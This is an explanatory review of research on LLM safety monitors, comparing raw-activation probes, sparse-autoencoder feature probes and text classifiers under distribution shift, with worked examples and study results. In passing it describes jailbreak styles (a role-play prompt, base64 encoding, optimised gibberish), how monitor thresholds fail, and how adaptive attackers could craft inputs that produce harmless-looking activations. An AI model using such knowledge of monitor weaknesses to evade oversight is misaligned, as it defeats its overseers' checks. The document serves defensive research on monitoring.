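# Do interpretability-derived features make safety monitors more robust to distribution shift?

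## What are the three kinds of monitor, and what can shift under them?

A safety monitor is a classifier that flags harmful requests, attacks or bad behaviour in the inputs and outputs of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents. Companies run monitors because a model's own training to refuse dangerous requests is unreliable. Users find phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get around this training, and attackers plant instructions in the emails and web pages that a model reads for a user (prompt injection). The monitor gives each input or output a score, and the surrounding system blocks or reviews anything that scores too high.

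Developers build a monitor from labelled examples and then run it on traffic that differs from them. This difference is called distribution shift, and monitors tend to fail under it. One proposal for making them more robust is to give them recognisable concepts extracted from inside the language model, instead of the model's raw internal numbers or the text alone. Testing this means comparing three monitors that differ mainly in their input. The raw probe uses the internal numbers, the feature probe uses the extracted concepts, and the text classifier uses only the text.

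### Activations and the raw probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta that appears throughout this research, each vector has 4,096 entries. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a prompt reflects much more than the last word.

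A raw probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector as its input. The usual form is logistic regression:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one weight per entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a probability. Training searches for the w and b that best separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built a raw probe of this kind on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activation at the last token of the user's message. Such a probe has 4,097 learned numbers and adds little computation to what the model has already done.

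### Sparse autoencoders and the feature probe

The single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because one entry typically responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models store concepts as directions in the activation space, and pack in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder rewrites the activation as a much longer list:

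z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix and b_enc a learned list of offsets. Each entry of z is a dictionary feature, which ideally fires on one recognisable concept. The function σ sets most entries to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists variants including TopK and BatchTopK, which keep only the largest values, and JumpReLU, which applies a separate learned threshold to each feature.

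A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training needs no labels. It adjusts both halves to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·L_reg(z)

where the first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation ĥ misses the original, the second, L_reg, grows as more features fire or fire more strongly, and α sets the exchange rate between them. (TopK-style versions enforce sparsity directly and can do without the second term.) A short list is easier to read but rebuilds the activation less faithfully.

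SAE features can leave out much of the variation in a model's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing from the features and unavailable to any classifier built on them alone. Even so, one feature fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in several languages.

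A feature probe is the same logistic regression with z in place of h. The obvious difficulty is size. Fomin used an SAE with 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active on a typical token, and a classifier with that many inputs can easily fit accidents of a modest training set. Many researchers therefore keep only a few features, and the most common way to choose them is by mean difference. For each feature i, compute

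d_i = |average of z_i over harmful examples − average of z_i over harmless examples|

and keep the k features with the largest d_i. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with k = 16 and k = 128 and then fitted logistic regression to the survivors. The alternative is to fit the regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that fitting and selection happen together. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both routes, the results were similar.

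Feature probes are attractive because their scores can be split into labelled contributions, each a weight times a feature's activation. One of Fomin's test prompts asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a universe without restrictions, and to explain how to synthesise energetic materials. The feature probe gives this prompt a 0.896 probability of being malicious. The largest contribution, about 15.9, comes from a feature labelled as toxic role-play (weight 9.84, activation 1.62), and a feature for chemicals and explosives adds about 3.2. But the third-largest, about 10.8, comes from a feature labelled as non-English text or encoding, although the prompt is in plain English. Each label summarises the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and it can be wrong or too narrow.

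### A worked example, with two ways of reading a prompt

Real SAEs are too large to follow by hand, so take a toy model whose activations have two entries, h = (h₁, h₂), and an SAE with four features:

- weapons = ReLU(h₁ − 0.5)
- role-play = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- cooking = ReLU(−h₁ − 0.5)
- thanks = ReLU(−h₂ − 0.5)

Suppose that on the training data the weapons feature averages 1.2 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones. Role-play averages 0.8 and 0.3, cooking 0.2 and 0.4, thanks 0.5 and 0.6. The mean differences are 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so selection with k = 2 keeps weapons and role-play. Let training then arrive at

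score = 2 × weapons + 1 × role-play − 2.

A probe needs one vector per prompt, and there are two common ways to get it. Last-token reading uses the feature values at the final token, while max-pooling uses each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

| | Activation | Weapons | Role-play | Cooking | Thanks | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2.5, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
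| Token 2 | (0.3, 1.5) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Token 3, last-token reading | (0.7, −1.1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| All tokens, max-pooling | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the monitor flags the prompt under max-pooling and passes it under last-token reading. (In practice developers fit separate weights for each reading; the toy keeps one set so that the arithmetic is comparable.)

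The same example illustrates the SAE's trade-off between accurate reconstruction and having few features fire. If the decoder adds the feature directions back together, it rebuilds token 1 as (2.0, 0) instead of (2.5, 0.2). Without the 0.5 offsets, the reconstruction would be exact, but two features would fire instead of one.

The toy example overstates the advantage of max-pooling. A real model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its last token is rarely this uninformative, and Smith and colleagues saw only a small advantage for max-pooling over reading one fixed position near the end of the prompt. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which reports preliminary results from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues estimated that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and they suspected that this contributed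 to overfitting. An entry-by-entry maximum makes less sense for raw activations, whose entries have no separate meanings. Attention-pooled probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, are a stronger choice there.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier works from the prompt or the response and needs no access to the model's internals, so a company can use one to monitor a model it rents from someone else. Some classifiers are small language models fine-tuned for the job, such as Meta's PromptGuard 2, which has 86 million parameters, and the much larger LlamaGuard. Others are general-purpose models used as judges, which a developer instructs to say whether a text is safe. A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no score to adjust, so the developer must rewrite the instruction to change how strict it is.

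The distinction between monitoring text and monitoring internals is not always clear. A probe can run on a sidecar, a small open model that processes the same text in parallel with the main one, and so use none of the main model's activations. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a system, in which probes on Llama-3.1-8B check messages to Rakuten's AI agents for personal information.

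Many of these monitors classify a model's inputs rather than its outputs. Fomin's probes classify prompts, as do those of Smith and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, and Goodfire's classify the tokens of user messages. Most of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets cover tasks unrelated to safety, such as recognising front-page headlines. These studies provide little direct evidence about catching misbehaviour in a model's own output.

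### Why a good ranking can hide a broken threshold

Researchers usually report a monitor's quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. But a monitor in use also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful examples it flags. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect where the threshold is set.

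Suppose five harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five harmful ones score 4.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.96. A threshold of 5.5 flags no harmless prompts and four of the five harmful ones. If the data changes so that every score rises by 2, AUROC is still 0.96 because the order is the same, but two of the five harmless prompts now exceed 5.5, a false-positive rate of 40%. If every score falls by 2 instead, AUROC is again 0.96, but the monitor catches only two of the five harmful prompts.

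Something close to this happens in real systems. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for raw probes at a target of 1% false positives, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated or further-trained version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The cause was a new model rather than new inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. On a million prompts of which one in a thousand is harmful, that change would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000, compared with at most 1,000 correct alarms.

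New inputs can also raise a monitor's false positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a raw probe's threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the probe on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The false positive rate was between 12% and 20% across four language models. They used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, but they estimated that chance could explain a rate of only up to roughly 9%. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false positives back down, but detection fell from 95% to 71% on one model and from 77% to 40% on another.

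A monitor can also have a high AUROC but detect poorly without any distribution shift. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that combined activations with observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives. This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic to be usable. Most comparisons of raw probes with feature probes report AUROC, so a lead for either means that it ranks cases better. That lead may not hold once a threshold is chosen, and Fomin found that the best threshold for a raw probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

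### What can shift

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. The term "out-of-distribution" covers several different kinds of change.

In a shift in attack style, attackers pursue the same harmful aim with a different trick. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on prompts disguised with four jailbreaks, including role-play scripts and machine-optimised gibberish, and tested them on two jailbreaks absent from training. A shift in language or encoding changes only the written form of a request. Bricken and colleagues converted a test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which writes data as letters and digits.

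Data from a new source differs in formatting, typical length and subject matter. The standard test is leave-one-dataset-out, which trains the monitor on all the datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin ran this test on 18 datasets. Moving from synthetic to real data is a special case of this shift. Goodfire could not train on customers' personal information, so it used training messages generated by a language model. The real messages were more varied in format and length, and had a different mix of names, addresses and phone numbers.

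These categories overlap in practice. One of Fomin's datasets consists of multilingual jailbreaks, and leaving it out changes source, language and attack style at once, so a good or bad result on it can't be attributed to any one of those changes.

The effect of a shift also depends on whether the harmless or the harmful traffic has changed. A new population of users changes the harmless traffic and can raise the false-positive rate, as in the chatbot prompts of Tehabsim and colleagues, while a new jailbreak changes the harmful traffic and can lower the detection rate. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three published text classifiers to give 1% false positives on ordinary prompts, then kept them fixed while varying the attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

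None of these tests includes an attacker, and the shifted data are fixed in advance rather than written to target the particular monitor. An adaptive attacker tries variants against the monitor and keeps whatever gets through, or, with access to the model, computes an input that produces harmless-looking activations. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a new jailbreak family. That is a good result under shift, but an attacker with twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Fomin warns that a good leave-one-dataset-out score is no evidence of adversarial robustness, and Tehabsim and colleagues study only attackers who submit published jailbreaks without optimising against the detector. Adversarial robustness does not guarantee robustness to shift either. A developer can harden a monitor against determined English-speaking jailbreakers and still have it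 flag harmless questions in Japanese.

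## Why would concept-level features be expected to survive a shift?

The case for feature probes depends on what a probe learns from its training data. Smith and colleagues, who published the argument and a test of it in March 2025, divide what a probe learns into three kinds of pattern. Noise appears only in the training examples and fails even on new data from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but fails elsewhere. For example, if only the harmless examples contain questions, a question mark predicts the label until the data change. True signal predicts the label both in that source and elsewhere.

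Enough data keeps a probe from fitting noise, and in their experiment both raw probes and feature probes classified held-out prompts from the training source almost perfectly. Any difference between the probes after a shift must then come from how much each relies on true signal rather than spurious correlation. Both patterns fit the training labels, so which one a probe relies on depends on the method's inductive bias, its built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well.

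Smith and colleagues expected sparse feature probes to have a better inductive bias than raw probes. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple logical expression of a few concepts, some that make a request harmful (danger, violence) and others that merely accompany harmful requests (the phrasing typical of jailbreaks). If an SAE represents each concept with one feature or a small cluster, a probe limited to a handful of features should rely on those and little else. A raw probe has thousands of weights, so it can combine weak signals from many irrelevant patterns.

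Kantamneni and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis. They expected the inductive bias to help little when balanced data was plentiful, so they looked for an advantage with scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift. These conditions test different things. Scarce data and wrong labels mainly increase the risk of fitting noise, which using only a few features helps reduce. But using few features doesn't protect against a spurious correlation, which may be the simplest and strongest pattern in the training set.

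The argument therefore holds only if the target consists of a few concepts, the SAE has a clean feature for each, and the selection step picks those features over the shortcuts. When the results went against their prediction, Smith and colleagues listed four ways it could have failed.

### Is harmful intent a simple function of a few concepts?

Even a perfect SAE, with one feature for every concept the language model uses, would not help if no simple combination of those concepts reproduces the labels. For example, whether a request counts as harmful can depend on how the labelling rules treat borderline cases such as fiction or security research. Smith and colleagues object that if harmfulness is so fuzzy, it is surprising that raw probes carried over to new data as well as they did.

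A reader's comment under their post suggests a version that avoids the difficulty. Suppose the model has its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, which matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent in most cases. A sparse feature probe picks up the model's concept, including where it differs from the labels. A raw probe can fit a direction closer to the benchmark's definition, and it will score better on shifted data that use the same definition. The SAE would then be working as intended, and the sparse probe's poor score would reflect a mismatch between the model's concepts and the benchmark's.

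In Smith and colleagues' experiment, a probe on any single feature failed to fit even the training data. We would expect this if the target combines many concepts, but also if a concept was learned badly.

### Does the autoencoder have the right features?

Even if the relevant concepts are few, the SAE may represent them badly. One known defect is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a weapons feature might not fire on prompts about nerve agents because the SAE has a separate feature for nerve agents, and a probe that kept only the weapons feature would miss those prompts.

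A dictionary that is too small causes a different defect. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial activations that contained two independent concepts. The second concept fired on 20% of examples and had no feature of its own. Training added this concept to the decoder's constant term at a strength of 0.2, as though it were faintly present in every example. When the concepts are correlated, part of the missing concept gets mixed into the learned features.

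The dictionary may also lack a direction the probe needs, so the probe has to approximate it from the available features. Smith and colleagues' raw probes showed a sign of this when they did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, mainly on shifted data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) suggest this lost information as a reason feature probes underperform at detecting known concepts, in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Losing information about shortcuts would be fine, since the original hope was that feature probes would ignore them, but losing true signal hurts the probe. SAE training uses no labels that could distinguish the two.

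Better SAEs may fix part of this. The training method in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) makes features more distinct but reconstruction somewhat worse. Probes built on a few of those features still improved at every sparsity level, so more distinct features can help a probe more than a more faithful reconstruction would.

Kantamneni and colleagues raise the possibility that even the model's true features would give only a mild advantage over raw probes, and they call for tests in settings where the true features are known. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They mixed up to 10,000 concepts, with only a few active in any one example, into activations with fewer dimensions than concepts. The task was to detect whether one particular concept exceeded 0.5, and the test set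 combined concepts in ways not seen in training. For example, concept 1 might appear in training only with concept 2, and concept 2 also with concept 3, while concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. A probe can do well in training by partly tracking concept 2, but it then fails when concept 1 appears without concept 2.

Geometry gives a further reason to expect trouble for raw probes here. Packing many concepts into fewer dimensions can bend a boundary that was straight in terms of the concepts, and a linear raw probe can draw only straight ones. By the paper's rough estimate, recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 would be enough only for the non-linear method. (The estimate is for recovering every concept, and detecting a single one can be easier.)

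Barin-Pacela and colleagues first used the true dictionary and a solver that runs a new search for each activation to find the few concepts that best reconstruct it. Accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 at every size they tried. With up to 500 concepts, a dictionary that a classical algorithm learned from the data reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a raw probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw probe at any size. The main problem was the SAE's dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong, and replacing the SAE's encoder with the solver did not close the gap.

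True concepts gave more than a mild advantage in this test, but the conditions were favourable because the label depended on a single concept. It is uncertain whether anything similar holds for harmful intent.

### Shortcuts have features too

Even with a better dictionary, spurious patterns may have features as clean as those for harm concepts, which is the last of Smith and colleagues' four problems. SAE training favours features that help reconstruct activations, so a dictionary can contain features for question marks and citation styles alongside those for weapons and fraud. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that their classifier used a feature for academic formatting as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

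An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a sparse probe. Suppose a dictionary has two relevant features, each either on or off, and the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A harm feature fires on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. A formatting feature fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, because the two halves of the training set came from different places. Within each class, the two features fire independently. The differences in mean between the classes are 0.8 for harm and 0.9 for formatting, so a developer who keeps only the feature with the larger difference keeps formatting. After the data shift, the formatting feature fires on half of each class, while the harm feature behaves as before.

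| Features in the probe | AUROC before shift | Accuracy before shift | AUROC after shift | Accuracy after shift, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | 0.95 | 95% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both | 0.99 | 95% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Harm only | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |

The two-feature probe weights each feature by its log-odds. The harm feature adds ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to the score when it fires and subtracts 2.2 when it doesn't. The formatting feature likewise adds or subtracts ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9. Because the formatting term is larger and the threshold is zero, the probe flags a prompt exactly when the formatting feature fires. After the shift, that feature fires on half of the prompts in each class.

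After the shift, the ranking is still better than chance. A random harmful prompt and a random harmless one have the same formatting half the time, and the harm feature then ranks them with an AUROC of 0.90. The other half of the time, their formatting differs and the difference determines the ranking, which is correct in half of those cases. The overall AUROC is the average of 0.90 and 0.50, or 0.70.

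The harm-only probe scores lowest of the three before the shift, so a developer who chose among them using held-out data from the training source would reject the only one that survives the shift. An L1 penalty also favours formatting, which is the first feature to receive any weight as the developer relaxes the penalty. This is because the penalty selects the feature most strongly correlated with the label, which need not be the cause.

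Sparsity can even make a probe less robust by concentrating its weight on a few shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, argue from theory and image experiments that relying on many different spurious features can help under shift, because each then matters less. In their example, one classifier uses an animal's shape and background, and another uses its shape and fur. Given a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the first labels it "cow" because of the grass and the second labels it "camel" because of the fur, but averaging their scores gives "dog".

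Using several shortcuts helps only if the shift doesn't break all of them. Suppose the two-feature probe above gains two more formatting cues, independent of the first and equally predictive. AUROC stays at 0.99 if the shift breaks one of the three cues, but falls to about 0.63 if it breaks all three, which is worse than with a single cue. This may be one reason a raw probe, which draws on many patterns, can beat a sparse feature probe when a shift leaves some of the raw probe's shortcuts intact.

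### Choosing features by what they mean

In the constructed example, someone could read the labels of the two features, keep the harm feature and discard the formatting feature, accepting a lower score on the training source. They would be using knowledge that the training labels don't contain. A raw probe has no comparable list of concepts to edit.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues removed irrelevant features from a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On test data with balanced genders, the classifier was right 61.9% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time for the worst combination of gender and profession. The researchers inspected the 67 features that contributed most to its decisions and judged 55 of them irrelevant to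 profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy to 88.5% overall and 76.0% for the worst group. Further training on the original data raised these to 93.1% and 89.0%, about as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. They used no additional labelled examples. They tried the same procedure on the model's individual neurons but abandoned it because almost none were interpretable.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise on a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B. Removing gender features by hand and retraining raised accuracy from 70.8% to 96.9% overall, and from 23.4% to 91.5% for the worst group. It is unclear how much of this gain came from human judgement, because a sparse probe on the same features reached 95.0% overall and 91.0% for the worst group. The paper does not make clear whether that baseline also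 involved removing irrelevant features. Marks has since noted, in a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, that a simple token-deletion method does well on the original task, which suggests that the task was easier than it looked.

Kantamneni and colleagues saw smaller gains when a language model judged the features. They had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features per task by relevance, with instructions to mark down spurious ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that shortcuts were not the main problem. Some relevant features did not fire on the new data, which better selection can't fix. For example, a "living room" feature did not fire on the French translation.

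Smith and colleagues guess that a mix of their four explanations applies. They had already used SAE features to find shortcuts in their training data and had removed those shortcuts from the data, which also helped the raw probe. Peng and colleagues think the real strength of SAEs is this kind of discovery, where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. A developer can use features to clean the data and then train a raw probe on it, so the deployed monitor doesn't have to be a feature probe.

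## Do feature probes catch attack styles absent from training?

Feature probes catch many jailbreaks they never saw in training, but raw probes have done better where researchers have compared the two on jailbroken prompts. The case for concepts looks strongest for this kind of shift, because a new jailbreak changes how a request is presented but not the request itself. *ConceptGuard* (2025) hypothesizes that different jailbreaks leave similar patterns in a model's activations, so a monitor that uses SAE features for those patterns should respond to how an attack works rather than to the surface of the prompt.

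### Unseen jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The label for harmful intent depends only on the request, so a jailbreak prompt counts as harmful whether or not the model refuses it.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The researchers made both classes harder to recognise by adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts and turning other harmful-looking prompts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text. They held back two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks (repeating a text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words) for the shifted test. Where jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, they trained on the weaker ones. The shifted test also used different collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse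 by mistake. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

The harmless tasks are important because they separate intent from subject matter. A request to capitalise a sentence about weapons has no harmful intent, but a monitor that reacts only to dangerous subjects will flag it. This may be partly why no single feature could fit even the training data.

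The raw probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single features generally did much worse, though one came close in some cases. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and classified new prompts from the same source almost perfectly. On the shifted set, probes with five or more features closed most of the gap to the raw probe but usually still did slightly worse, whereas Smith and colleagues had predicted that they would do better.

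They also tested whether the SAE caused the gap. Google's public SAEs for this model were trained on general text, not on the model's chat responses. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half of the gap, and retraining them from scratch on chat data worked about as well. The lack of chat data therefore explains part of the gap. Adding the probes' own training prompts, including the attacks, to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

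The raw probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect feature probe could have beaten it by only 0.001, and this experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for feature probes. The result still counts against the original prediction, because the sparse probes' scores fell more from familiar to shifted data than the raw probe's did. The SAE-guided cleaning of the training data may also account for some of the raw probe's score.

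It is also unclear which part of the shift hurt the feature probes, because the jailbreaks, the harmless tasks and the source collections all changed at once and the researchers reported a single score for the whole shifted set.

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) suggests one reason why raw probes may easily catch unseen jailbreaks. In three small open models, optimised jailbreaks generally produced activations further from those of harmless prompts than plainly worded harmful requests did. A disguise that gets a request past the model's refusal training may therefore make it stand out more to a probe. The evidence comes partly from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Standing out would also not have been enough to identify a jailbreak in Smith and colleagues' test, where many harmless prompts had odd wrappers too.

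### Larger losses on four models

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets. The feature probes did worse than the raw probes on every model, even though three of the four raw probes were well short of a perfect score and left room for improvement.

| Model | Raw probe AUROC | Feature probe AUROC | Difference |
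|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman calculated the differences before rounding. The gap persisted when Rahman tried other layers, wider SAEs, nonlinear classifiers and transfer between datasets. Rahman attributes the gap to information that the SAE discards. A probe given both the raw activations and the SAE features achieved between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance, so adding the features sometimes hurt and at best helped a little.

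The Llama-3.1-8B score of 0.477 is worse than guessing, which could have at least three explanations. The features might contain no usable signal, so that the score fell below 0.5 by chance. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless test prompts, for example, the AUROC of a useless classifier typically varies by about 0.03 in either direction. The probe might instead have learned a pattern that reverses on the test data, such as a formatting cue that marks harmful prompts in one dataset and harmless prompts in another. Or the set-up might contain a mismatch, such as an SAE designed for activations on a different scale.

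The first explanation can't be true of Llama-3.1-8B features in general. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained a probe on features from the same model, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.919, so these features can carry the signal. This doesn't contradict Rahman's result, because they used different data and possibly a different SAE or layer. Rahman's project page doesn't give the training and test data behind each score, so the other two explanations remain possible. The 0.477 is therefore weak evidence about feature probes in general. The losses of more than 0.2 on the two Gemma models are harder to dismiss, although they are much larger than any Smith and colleagues saw with a moderate number of features.

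### When only the packaging of a prompt changes

Mei and Ma studied a milder shift than a new jailbreak. They trained feature probes on 1,200 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, using Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the probes and their thresholds and rewrote 300 test prompts in six ways that preserved the original request. Two of these were small edits that added punctuation or swapped a non-essential word. The other four added text around the prompt, such as an unrelated sentence or a formatting label.

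Changes like these strongly affect which features are active. Mei and Ma measured this effect on 1,000 ordinary prompts with 27 SAEs, always at the same word of the original prompt. After they added surrounding text, 45% to 50% of the active features had been inactive before. After the small edits, 13% to 20% had been.

Despite this, the probes' rankings barely changed. On Gemma, AUROC was 0.941 for the original prompts and 0.926 to 0.938 for the rewritten ones. On Llama, it was 0.919 before rewriting and 0.906 to 0.923 after. Because the probes used 415 and 862 features, many of the individual changes could cancel out. This is less likely in a probe with only a handful of features, which may be one reason sparse probes transferred less well in Smith and colleagues' test.

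The decisions were less stable than the rankings. Rewriting changed the verdict on between 4.2% and 9.5% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of rewriting. Prompts that had originally scored close to the threshold were the most likely to change. A few features caused much of the error on rewritten prompts. When Mei and Ma reset about 20 features per prompt to their original values inside the probe's calculation, about 72% of those errors disappeared.

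On Gemma, compared with the small edits, the added text also pushed the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts towards "harmful". This kind of shift adds false alarms but has little effect on AUROC.

Even on the original prompts, these probes missed 23% of harmful requests on Gemma and 33% on Llama, at thresholds meant to give 5% false positives. Mei and Ma designed the study to trace score changes to particular features, not to compare types of probe, so it is unclear whether fewer of a raw probe's classifications would have changed.

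### Features that transfer without representing harm

SAE features have had more success at stopping jailbreaks than at detecting them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that compares a model's features on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, selects those that differ, and shifts their values while the model runs. Across four models and twelve attacks, the defence outperformed the baselines, particularly out of distribution.

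*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this result shows concepts carrying over to new attacks. In a reproduction of the feature selection on one model, 21 of the 25 selected features were positional, meaning they respond to a token's position rather than the meaning of the text around it. The paper still credits such features with defending against unseen jailbreaks. Success on new attacks therefore doesn't establish that a method has found anything like a concept of harmful intent.

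### Detection without examples of attacks

Anomaly detectors train only on safe data, so they have no training attacks to overfit. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. The drawback is that they can flag unusual but safe traffic and miss attacks that look normal.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on six models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used the activation at the last token of the model's response, so their detectors classify an exchange after the model has answered. For each model, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 206,000 safe examples. The unsafe test data covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and eight types of attack.

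Their simplest method, FreqMask-KM, starts from the observation that similar safe examples tend to activate the same small set of features. It has four steps:

1. Convert every safe example into SAE features.
2. Group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and record each cluster's average feature values.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often on safe data (between 25 and 400, depending on the model).
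4. For a new example, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences from its averages over the kept features.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_j|

where the sum runs over the kept features, z_j is the value of feature j for the new example and μ_j is its average in the nearest cluster. Suppose the method keeps three features, whose averages in the nearest cluster are 2.0, 0 and 0.5. An example with values 0.6, 0.1 and 1.5 scores 1.4 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2.5. If nearly all safe examples score below 2, the monitor flags it.

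Chen and colleagues compared this method with several standard anomaly detectors and with a second method of their own, LearnedMask-LoRA, which adapts the SAE to the cluster and scores each activation by how badly the adapted SAE reconstructs it. The averages below cover the five larger models.

| Detector | Input | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD (distance to the nearest of several learned centres) | Raw activations | 0.692 |
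| CVDD | SAE features | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis (distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation) | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture (how probable the example is under a model of safe data) | Raw activations | 0.903 |
| FreqMask-KM | SAE features | 0.904 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | SAE features | 0.909 |

The rise from 0.692 to 0.806 is the paper's clearest evidence in favour of features, but it comes from improving a weak detector. The Gaussian mixture does about as well on raw activations as the best methods do on features. In the CVDD comparison, the raw version passes activations through a small network that it trains, and the feature version uses the SAE instead of that network. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping a network that had learned a poor representation. Chen and colleagues claim that detection is feasible because safe data occupies a few dimensions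 locally, and they write that they do not claim SAE features are a good representation.

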